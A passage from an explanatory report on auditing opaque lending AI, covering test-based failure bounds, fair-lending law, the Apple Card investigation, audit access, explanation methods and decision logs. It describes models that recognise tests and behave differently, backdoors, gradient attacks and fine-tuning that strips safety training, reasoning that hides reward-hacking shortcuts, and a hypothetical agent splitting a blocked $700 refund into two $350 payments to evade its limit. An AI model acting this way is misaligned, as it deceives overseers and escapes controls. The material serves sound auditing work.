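The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So

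p ≈ 3/n = 3/300 = 1%

At 20,000 disputes a month, a failure rate of 1% means 200 mistakes a month. The agent may make none, but the staff cannot rule out 200. To lower the upper bound to 20 mistakes a month, they would need 3,000 tests without a failure. To lower it to two, they would need 30,000, which is more disputes than the agent handles in a month. A single failure among the original 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%, or a little over 300 mistakes a month.

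Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The 1% figure is based on the assumption that the tests are independent random draws from the disputes the agent will meet.

The worst errors come from test cases that differ from real ones. For example, the staff might have written the 300 complaints themselves, in tidy English and about one transaction each, while 10% of real complaints concern several transactions. The agent could fail on every complaint of that sort and still pass all 300 tests. It would then make 2,000 mistakes a month, ten times the supposed maximum. Drawing the tests at random from real disputes removes most of this problem, but only for the kinds of complaint that customers have already sent. A fraudster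 who discovers a wording that reliably gets a refund will reuse it and share it, so a failure that ordinary customers would trigger once in 50,000 complaints could become common within a week.

The bound is also too low if the tests overlap. If the 300 complaints are really 30 complaints reworded ten times each, the lender may have little more than 30 independent tests, which would put the bound close to 10%. If the staff who mark the answers notice only half of the agent's mistakes, the bound doubles to 2%. And if the developers corrected the agent after each failure and reran the same 300 complaints until it passed, they have shown that it can handle those complaints, but very little about how it would handle others.

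The calculation counts a wrong refund of $5 the same as one of $5,000. The lender might reasonably check a much larger share of the disputes over large amounts and calculate a separate bound for them.

### Unequal approval rates and US law

An average can conceal a group of customers for whom the system works badly, so testers measure errors group by group. They also compare the decisions. Suppose the credit model approves 45% of applicants from one group and 60% from another. The ratio is

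0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

US agencies that enforce employment law have, since 1978, treated a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign, and people who test lending models often apply the same threshold to approval rates. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 15 percentage points in approval rates between two groups of 40 applicants, but would almost never do so between two groups of 1,000.

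A model can treat similar people alike and still produce a real gap in approval rates between two groups. Suppose it approves 75% of applicants with strong credit histories and 25% of those with weak ones, whichever group they belong to. If 40% of the first group and 70% of the second have strong histories, the model will approve 45% of the first group and 60% of the second. The gap may still be harmful, because the lender may be measuring "strong history" in a way that marks people down for something that has little to do with whether they repay.

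A ratio of 1 would not prove that the model is fair either. Casper and colleagues note that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still be biased in how it reaches its decisions. For example, a model could approve equal shares of both groups but choose the wrong people from one of them. The examiner should also ask whether approved borrowers in each group default at similar rates, and whether the lender has looked for a fairer model of similar accuracy. If dropping one input, such as time at the current address, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by only 0.002, the lender would have trouble justifying its use.

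Whether a firm would have to defend its system's results in court depends on the law. US law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex) from disparate impact (applying a neutral policy that falls more heavily on one group without a legitimate reason). The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending. For decades Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test".

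The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now oversees the regulation, removed the effects test in April 2026. The agency reasons in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the Act lacks the wording about effects that led the Supreme Court to allow disparate-impact claims under other statutes. The opposing argument draws on the Act's history. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments said that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives, and the Federal Reserve Board relied on that history when it wrote the effects test into the regulation in 1977. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this Act allows disparate-impact claims.

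The change took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations had already sued in May, but according to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. According to the blog, the case is likely to reach the Supreme Court eventually. On 29 October, Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers had brought a second suit in a different court.

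As of December 2026, Regulation B does not make the example lender liable for an unequal effect alone. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, and a ratio of 0.75 might prompt an examiner to look for it. Home loans are different because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but federal agencies have lost interest in bringing them. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact in August.

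Some states are moving the other way. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which the industry complains pushes lenders towards choices based on race (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). California's legislature passed a bill to step up fair-lending enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). A lender that operates in several states would be unwise to stop measuring the ratio.

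### The Apple Card investigation

New York's Department of Financial Services assessed whether an opaque lending system used by Goldman Sachs, the issuer of the Apple Card, discriminated against women, relying mainly on records of the system's decisions. In November 2019, about three months after the card launched, customer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's "black box algorithm" had given him 20 times the credit limit it gave his wife. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property together. PYMNTS's *Apple, Goldman Cleared Of Unlawful Lending Discrimination Claims* quotes the complaint and reports Goldman's response that the algorithm considered only creditworthiness, not gender, age or race.

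Other customers made similar complaints. The Department opened its investigation the same month (Goodwin, *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA*, 2021). It examined allegations that the bank offered women lower limits and unfairly refused some of them.

The investigators read thousands of documents from the two companies, interviewed applicants and obtained underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York residents who had applied for the card. They examined the bank's policies for disparate treatment, including any sign that it had intentionally judged applicants by sex. According to *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims*, the Department's Consumer Examinations Unit tested for disparate impact by checking the underwriting data for unequal outcomes between women and men with equivalent credit characteristics.

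Analysts usually make such comparisons with a regression, for example

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × woman + c₁ × credit score + c₂ × income + c₃ × debt + …

where P is the chance of approval and "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. If b is close to zero, being a woman makes little difference once the other factors are taken into account. A similar equation with the credit limit on the left tests whether women get lower limits. One difficulty is that US lenders generally may not ask credit-card applicants their sex, so analysts often have to infer it from first names. Wrong guesses mix the two groups together and make a real gap look smaller than it is. A large sample helps with chance variation but does not correct this.

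The Department's March 2021 report found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had comparable outcomes. Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021) reports that the Department found no evidence of unlawful disparate treatment or disparate impact. This is compatible with what happened to the Hanssons, because a lender scores each applicant separately. Spouses who share an income can have very different credit records if, say, one of them holds the mortgage and all the older cards.

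The Department did criticize the companies, saying that poor customer service and a perceived lack of transparency had undermined trust in the credit decisions, according to Banking Dive. Approved applicants originally had to wait six months before appealing their terms. The companies changed this policy after the investigation began, and took steps to explain decisions better and help refused applicants improve their credit.

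The case is good evidence that a supervisor can answer a precise question about a black box without examining its internal workings. But the method takes credit characteristics as given. If some women have thin credit records because the family's loans were in their husbands' names, a bank that scores those records consistently will pass the test and still lend those women less.

The finding also covered only lending decisions. The CFPB later took action against both companies over other failures with the card, which a comparison of credit limits would not have uncovered. According to *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra*, these failures affected hundreds of thousands of users and included mishandled disputes and wrongful charges.

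### How much access an assessor needs

Most of these tests require only black-box access, in which the assessor sends inputs and sees outputs. Casper and colleagues argue that this is too little for a rigorous audit. Assessors cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. They are likely to miss failures with unusual triggers, such as a backdoor, in which a hidden phrase planted during training sets off bad behaviour. They also cannot test a system's parts separately, so they may not be able to tell a safe model from an unsafe one behind a good filter. And a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

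White-box access lets an assessor examine a model's inner workings, including its parameters, and compute gradients, which measure how much each small change to the input or to an internal number would alter the output. A program can use gradients to find a harmful input much faster than by trial and error. According to Casper and colleagues, searches of this kind on open models produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed models. An assessor who can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) can also check whether harmful abilities that the developer suppressed are still there. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of a language model's safety training.

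Casper and colleagues add a category they call outside-the-box access, which covers information about how the developer built and uses the system. An assessor who knows what the developer has already tested, for instance, can focus on the rest.

| Form of access | What the assessor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets, attacks by hand or by trial and error |
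| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each candidate word | Attacks that use this information |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the model, run on the developer's servers without copying the parameters | Gradient searches, study of internal activity, fine-tuning |
| White-box | The whole system, including the parameters | The same analyses, run directly |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, details of use, internal test results | Checks on data and methods, better-aimed tests |

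Developers object that deeper access could leak trade secrets, or the model itself, which criminals could then misuse. It also costs more, because assessors need scarce skills and the developer's staff have to help them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, which lets assessors query the system, as the minimum for an informative audit. Its reasons are that queries show how the actual system behaves, work on any type of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. This largely fits with the view that black-box access can be insufficient, since the paper sets only a minimum and leaves open when an audit needs more.

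Intermediate forms of access partly address the objection about confidentiality. An assessor can send analyses to the developer's servers through a programming interface and receive only the results. In one version, the assessor develops tests with full access to a mock model, then submits them to run on the real one. Assessors can also work in a secure room at the developer's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and rules on conflicts of interest can bind assessors, as they do financial auditors. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the interfaces are hard to design, because some internal results that seem harmless would let an assessor reconstruct the model's parameters. They propose a procedure for developers to contest particular requests.

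The cost objection is stronger for the example lender than for a supervisor of advanced AI developers. The lender built its own credit model and can show an examiner everything, so confidentiality is hardly an issue. For the dispute agent, full access to the vendor's model would be expensive, and even with it, current interpretability tools could not reliably explain a refused refund. The vendor's internal test results would probably be more useful and cheaper to provide. The assessors' report should state what access they had. Casper and colleagues warn that a weak audit can do harm by leading the public or a regulator to trust a system without good reason. Readers are less likely to make that mistake if they know that the assessors could only send queries.

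### Models that may recognise a test

Conclusions from tests depend on the system behaving the same way in use as it did during testing. Developers of advanced language models have reported signs that their models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. Some of this evidence, such as that from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, comes from the models' internal activity rather than their written output.

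Recognising a test matters if the model then behaves differently, which it may not. Emissions testing has had a similar problem. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only while the test lasted. The cars passed in the laboratory and emitted far more on the road. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a language model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

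If the dispute agent behaves differently under test, it has two failure rates, p(test) and p(use). The 300 tests put a bound of 1% on p(test), but even 3,000 more of the same kind would put no bound on p(use). Here too, test inputs differ from real ones, but the difference is harder to correct because the tester may not know which detail reveals the test, such as an invented customer name, a round sum of money or a complaint that is too neatly written. The credit model does not have this problem unless somebody builds it in, because an archived application consists of the same kinds of numbers as a live one.

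Testers can make their cases more realistic, but they cannot be sure they have removed every clue that the cases are tests. A better check for the lender is to let the agent decide real disputes as usual, then have staff review 300 of them chosen at random. The agent cannot treat the chosen disputes differently, because nobody chooses them until after it has decided. If staff find no mistakes, the 1% bound applies to the agent's actual work that month. However, staff discover a wrongful refusal only after it has happened, so the lender still needs tests before release and a way to correct such decisions.

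## Explanations of single outputs and how far to trust them

An applicant refused by the credit model will usually want to know why, and an AUC measured on 10,000 other people doesn't explain the refusal. Firms with opaque models mostly use post hoc explanations. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the most widely used methods in the 2024 survey of UK financial firms were SHAP and measures of feature importance (a feature is one of the model's inputs, such as income).

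### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides a prediction among the features. It uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a joint profit among partners:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's average prediction when only the applicant's values for the features in S are known. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This is equivalent to revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in v when feature i is revealed.

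Suppose the credit model used only income and debt. For one applicant, the predicted risk of default is 0.10 with neither feature known, 0.06 with income alone, 0.20 with debt alone and 0.12 with both. If income comes first, it moves the prediction from 0.10 to 0.06. If it comes second, it moves the prediction from 0.20 to 0.12. The same reasoning applies to debt, so

income = ½ × (−0.04 − 0.08) = −0.06

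debt = ½ × (0.10 + 0.06) = +0.08

Together the contributions account for the change of +0.02 from the average applicant's risk to this applicant's. They always add up in this way, which is an advantage over most rival methods. Calculating them exactly can take a lot of computation. Twenty features have more than a million possible sets, so for a neural network the software estimates the contributions from a sample of those sets. Faster methods exist for models built from decision trees.

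A network cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills each gap with values taken from other people and averages the results. The lender has to choose those people, and in the example it used all applicants. If it had instead used only applicants who had narrowly passed, who tend to earn more and also to owe more, the four predictions might be 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. Income would then contribute +0.01 and debt +0.02. Income would now count against the applicant instead of in their favour, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

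*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with two groups of people. Comparing a person with everyone instead of with the person's own group moved almost the whole attribution from one feature to the other.

Correlated features cause a different problem, because their contributions depend on how the analyst fills in missing values. Suppose a model that uses income and ignores postcode gives an applicant from a poor district a risk of 0.16, against an average of 0.10. If the analyst fills in missing incomes at random from all applicants, postcode contributes nothing and income contributes +0.06. If the analyst instead draws them from people in the applicant's postcode, who tend to be poor, knowing the postcode alone raises the prediction to 0.14. Postcode then gets ½ × (0.04 + 0) = +0.02 and income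 gets +0.04.

An examiner who wants to know whether the model uses postcode needs the version that fills in feature values at random, because the other version can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. But random filling also creates impossible applicants, such as someone with a $15,000 income and a $900,000 mortgage, and the model's predictions for them may be meaningless.

### LIME and counterfactual explanations

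LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model around one case. The software makes a few thousand slightly altered copies of the application, runs the credit model on each, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a linear equation to the results. For the applicant with a risk of 0.12, the equation might be

risk ≈ 0.12 + 0.03 × (extra debt) − 0.01 × (extra income)

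with both amounts in units of $10,000. These coefficients describe what would happen if the application changed a little. They are not shares of the prediction, so nobody should compare them directly with SHAP's figures.

The analyst chooses how close an altered copy must be to the original to count, and a different choice can change the equation. The equation may also fit the model's predictions poorly. R² measures the share of the variation in those predictions that the equation reproduces, from 0 for none to 1 for all. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), the median R² for LIME was 0.545, and about one in five explanations had an R² below 0.5. Examiners can ask lenders that use LIME for this number, because it is easy to record with every explanation.

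A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the decision. If the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 0.10, the equation above suggests that this applicant would have passed with $7,000 less debt or $20,000 more income. The lender can check either claim by running the altered application through the credit model. Which change is "smaller" depends on how the lender weighs a dollar of debt against a dollar of income and which changes it thinks an applicant could make.

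A single decision can have many counterfactuals. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for every individual in a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features each. They also generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant from one model and tested them on a second model that had reached the same decision. Fewer than half changed the second model's decision. An applicant who spends a year paying off $7,000 on the lender's advice could therefore be refused again under version 4.4 of the lender's model.

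### Who needs which explanation

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender to notify a refused applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. A statement that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these notices, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted, so "length of residence" is acceptable even if the applicant cannot tell whether it was too short.

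The commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons to give when a credit scoring system refuses an applicant. The lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Any other method that produces substantially similar results is also acceptable. The SHAP example used these two averages as baselines, and switching from one to the other added income to debt as a reason. The comparison is simple on a scorecard because each factor has its own points. A neural network has no separate points to compare, and the commentary doesn't specify how closely a SHAP list must match the results of the two accepted methods.

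If an application passes the model but an underwriter then refuses it, the reasons in the notice must come from the underwriter's review.

Lenders that use AI may not tick reasons on the CFPB's sample form if none of them is accurate, according to a 2023 circular (CFPB, 2023). The CFPB withdrew that circular in May 2025, along with a 2022 circular on refusals by complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The duty to give accurate reasons remains because it is in the regulation itself. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary of the April 2026 rule, lists three changes, none of which concerns the notices that give these reasons.

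In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken", according to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. The text doesn't mention features or scores. A deployer might comply by explaining that the model scored the application, that no employee reviewed it, and that debt was the main factor.

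It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies to credit scoring. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the postponement in *Article 113* covers only parts of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed parts include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no credit model is high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted it to apply later.

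The applicant can also rely on an older right to an explanation under the EU's data protection law. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The Court held that the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over the algorithm would not achieve this. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may add little to this right in practice.

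The lender's validators, the staff who check the model before approval, need to understand it as a whole. They can compute SHAP values for thousands of applicants and rank the features by the average size of their SHAP values. If "number of calls from collections" ranks first, they have probably found a mistake in the training data, because the lender makes those calls only after a borrower falls behind. The explanation only has to point them to a possible problem, which they can confirm in the data.

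To check whether the reasons in the lender's notices are accurate, an examiner can take 200 refusals and replace the value of the main listed factor in each with a typical value. The examiner can then separately do the same for a factor the notice left out. If changing the omitted factor usually improves the score more, the notices are misleading people.

### Evidence on faithfulness, stability and disagreement

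An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually did. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied a faithfulness check to SHAP and LIME across many models of similar accuracy. On Californian house prices, both methods failed the check 6% of the time. On wine quality, SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%. On a rank correlation where random attributions would score about zero, SHAP scored 0.63 on the housing data and 0.29 on the wine data. Both methods picked up something real about the models, but how much depended heavily on the data, and a lender cannot assume that its own data resemble the housing data.

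A single measure of faithfulness may not settle how far to trust an explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, published in November 2026, is about conflicts between such measures.

The second well-studied weakness is instability. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same application can give different reasons. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) tested explanations of a neural network on data about bank customers and applicants for home equity credit. LIME and SHAP both had average robustness scores below 0.50, which the researchers treat as highly unstable, and they left both methods out of their main analysis. A method that reads the network's internal values scored much higher, and the lender could use such a method on its own credit model.

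*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found that stability also depended on the type of model. On German loan data, LIME's score ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across four kinds of model built from decision trees. SHAP was generally more stable than LIME on that data, and also in a comparison in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). A lender that must choose between the two for its notices therefore has a fair reason to prefer SHAP, though a stable method can still give the wrong reasons every time.

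The best evidence on disagreement between methods is older. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal by one method and against it by another. The team then measured disagreement among six methods. One of its measures is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

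agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

If SHAP and LIME each produce four reasons for refusing an applicant and two are the same, their agreement is 0.5, and half the reasons in the notice depend on which method the lender uses.

For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on the German loan data, which have more features. Disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than for simple logistic regression. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same positions. But SHAP and LIME agreed closely on photographs when the researchers divided each picture into large patches. In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs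 of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose an applicant's income is so low that another $1,000 would not change the score. LIME gives income almost no weight because small changes have no effect. SHAP may give it the largest contribution because the applicant earns far less than the average person in the comparison group. The applicant would probably want the SHAP result on a refusal notice, and the LIME result when deciding whether to ask for a small pay rise before reapplying.

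*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods of explaining them agree. A lender would then have fewer conflicting explanations to reconcile, but two methods that agree can still both be unfaithful to the model.

The studies from 2025 and 2026 use different data and measures, so their results can't establish a trend. However, they show that researchers still find instability and unfaithfulness without much difficulty in the same two methods that had these problems in 2022.

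### When the firm has an interest in the answer

A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation, but a lender that has refused someone a loan may want the explanation that is hardest to dispute. Bordt and colleagues call the lender's situation adversarial and argue that post hoc explanations are unsuitable for it.

They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so an explanation depends on the firm's choice of method, settings, comparison group and exact form of the model. Respectable options can produce different explanations. On a set of medical records, for example, the researchers trained two models that agreed on 94% of predictions, and SHAP could still explain the same prediction differently for each. A firm can try several combinations and keep the one that suits it, without lying or leaving anything for an outsider to detect. A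 firm can also deceive outright, by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but not against the unrealistic ones that SHAP and LIME use to query it.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query the model to verify the explanations might as well ignore them and test the model directly for suspected problems, such as discrimination.

This is convincing for an examiner who suspects discrimination, and group comparisons of the kind New York's investigators made are much better evidence than SHAP charts. It is less convincing for the refused applicant, who cannot query the model and has no other source of reasons. A supervisor can also limit the lender's freedom by requiring it to fix its method, settings and comparison group in writing before it makes any decisions. The supervisor can then recompute a sample of notices to check whether the lender kept to them.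 The lender would still have chosen the model, but it would have done so before knowing which applicants would complain.

Counterfactual explanations are less prone to this problem than Bordt and colleagues' argument might suggest. A lender can still pick a convenient one out of a hundred, but if it tells an applicant that $7,000 less debt would have been enough to get the loan, running the model once with that lower debt can show whether the claim is true.

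### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. When the dispute agent refuses a refund, it may first write that the hotel's terms allowed no cancellation and that the customer had accepted them. This text is easier to read than a SHAP chart, but it is another output of the model and may leave out what determined the decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was present, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average,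 Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

The team also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

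Those models are now old, so the example lender should not assume that the model behind its agent would produce similar figures. The lender cannot inspect its vendor's training, but it can ask whether the vendor ever rewarded or penalised the reasoning text. A model penalised for writing that it took a shortcut could learn to keep taking the shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning. The lender can also run the hint experiment on its own agent. Staff might take 200 complaints that the agent refused and add to each a sentence in which the customer claims to have 80,000 followers online. They should run both versions of each complaint several times, because some decisions will change by chance. Suppose the sentence turns 30 refusals into refunds, more than chance would explain, and the reasoning mentions followers in only 9 of them. The agent then favours people who might embarrass the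 lender, and its reasoning does not show this in the other 21 cases.

The test requires access to the reasoning, but some vendors show customers only a summary, which can omit parts of the full text. The lender should therefore record whether it has the full text or a summary.

### What the lender can explain about its two systems

| Question about one decision | Credit model | Dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
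| Which factors counted most? | SHAP can rank them against a stated comparison group | The written reasoning suggests factors to test |
| What would have changed the result? | A counterfactual, confirmed by one run | An altered complaint, run many times |
| Did a particular detail matter? | Change it and rerun | Change it and rerun many times |
| Was the decision right? | Explanations cannot settle this | Explanations cannot settle this, but may expose an error |

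For the agent, the answer to a counterfactual question is a change in probability. If the agent refunds a complaint in 3 of 20 runs as written, and in 17 of 20 with a receipt attached, the lender can reasonably tell the customer that the missing receipt was probably the reason for the refusal.

Results on news articles suggest that the usual methods for dividing a prediction among features work poorly on long text. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Monetary Authority of Singapore's finding that established methods for explaining the outputs of generative AI are generally lacking. The agent's written reasoning can still be useful, even when it isn't a faithful account of what caused the output. If the agent writes that the customer sent no receipt, but the receipt is in the file, a reviewer has found a mistake and should reopen the dispute.

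## Records that make decisions traceable

A reviewer can discover that the dispute agent overlooked a receipt only if the lender kept both the receipt and what the agent wrote about the case. To check whether $7,000 less debt would have got an applicant a loan, the lender needs the original application and the version of the model that scored it. Nobody knows in advance which cases will matter, so the system has to record all of them automatically in a log of events as it runs. A good log provides traceability, the ability to link an output to the data, model version, settings, people and actions behind it.

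### The record of one credit decision

The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* lists what a firm should be able to produce for any single case. It wants a timestamped account of what happened, a description of the system in force at the time, the inputs that mattered and their sources, and the people responsible for checks and later changes. For one refused loan, the example lender's record might look like this:

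| Field | Entry | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Application 88213; 14 September 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | Match the record to the applicant's notice |
| Input data | Income $41,000, debt $23,000 and 18 other features | Run the model again |
| Source of each input | Income: the applicant's own statement, unchecked. Debt: credit bureau report of that day | Find a wrong or unverified figure |
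| Model version | 4.3, with the hash of the model file | Confirm which model ran |
| Threshold | Refuse above 0.10, from 2 June 2026 | Separate the model's estimate from the lender's policy |
| Output | Risk 0.12; refuse | Compare with the rerun |
| Reviewer | Underwriter 0672; opened the file at 10:58, confirmed at 11:03 | Judge whether anyone really looked |
| Later changes | 2 October: income corrected to $52,000, risk now 0.09, loan approved | See what the lender knew, and when |

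The threshold is easy to forget because it isn't part of the model. If the lender lowers it from 0.15 to 0.10, an applicant with a risk of 0.12 who would have been approved before the change will be refused after it. If the record omits the threshold, a reviewer might spend a week looking for a fault in the model when only the threshold had changed. The lender should add corrections as new entries and keep the original, because it based its first decision on the original figures.

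Data lineage is a record of where data came from and what happened to it. It begins with the source of each input and should also cover the data used to build the model. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends giving each dataset version and each training run a unique identifier, so that engineers can trace a model back to its training data. A reviewer could then go from this refusal to version 4.3, to the training run in June, and to the program that regrouped the income bands. If that program put incomes of $41,000 in the wrong band, the reviewer has found a cause without understanding the network, and can follow the lineage forward to list the other applicants affected.

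A log can contain every decision and still be nearly useless. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coverage, the share of relevant actions that are recorded, from fidelity, the share of necessary fields that are preserved for each action. A lender that logs only the time and output of every credit decision has perfect coverage but very low fidelity.

They also prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the firm obeyed the rule, however many events the log holds. For example, the lender's rule says that an employee must review refunds above $500 before payment. If the log has the amount, the payment time and the word "approved", but no time of approval, an examiner can't tell whether the review came first. The lender can avoid this with little effort by going through its rules before launch and listing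 the fields each one needs.

### What an agent adds

The credit model does one calculation, but the dispute agent may take a dozen steps, each depending on the earlier ones. The lender therefore needs a trace, an ordered record of everything the agent received and did at each step.

| Part of the trace | Entry for one refused refund |
|---|---|
| System prompt (the lender's standing instructions to the model) | Full text of version 17 |
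| Model and settings | The vendor's exact version name; the settings that control randomness |
| Retrieved documents | The complaint, the receipt and the hotel's terms as they stood that day |
| Tool calls and replies | The transaction lookup, with its exact parameters, and the full reply or error |
| Permissions | May read card transactions; may refund up to $500 without approval |
| Identity | Agent copy 31, working on behalf of the disputes team |
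| Approvals | Who approved or refused what, when, and what was on their screen |
| Outside services | Version of the fraud-scoring service that the agent consulted |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar record for each action, with separate fields for what the model proposed, what ran and what changed as a result. Separate fields are useful when the three differ. For example, the agent might propose a refund of $50, a faulty tool might request $500 instead, and the payment system might reject the request. A log that recorded only "refund: failed" would hide the tool's error.

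Failed attempts belong in the trace as well. Nian and colleagues found that current tools rarely represent retries, fallbacks and approvals as distinct stages. Suppose the agent tries to refund $700, is blocked by the $500 limit, and then pays two refunds of $350. Each payment looks proper by itself, and only the record of the blocked attempt shows that the agent got round the limit.

Agents often act through a person's account, which makes their actions hard to trace. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), systems often log an agent's action exactly as if the user had taken it. As a remedy, the paper describes a credential with separate identifiers for the person who delegated the task and the agent that carried it out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and recommends identifying each running copy of an agent. If the lender runs 40 copies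 and one still has last month's system prompt, an identifier shared by all 40 will not show which one it is.

Researchers disagree about whether to keep the model's written reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log it, including plans that the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and vendors may contractually forbid customers to log it. The lender should probably keep the reasoning where its contract allows, but treat it as another output rather than as the cause of the decision.

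Even a full technical trace can omit what the people involved were doing. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. An entry reading "approved by employee 0672" does not show whether that employee thought they were checking the amount or deciding the whole dispute.

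### Duties under the EU AI Act

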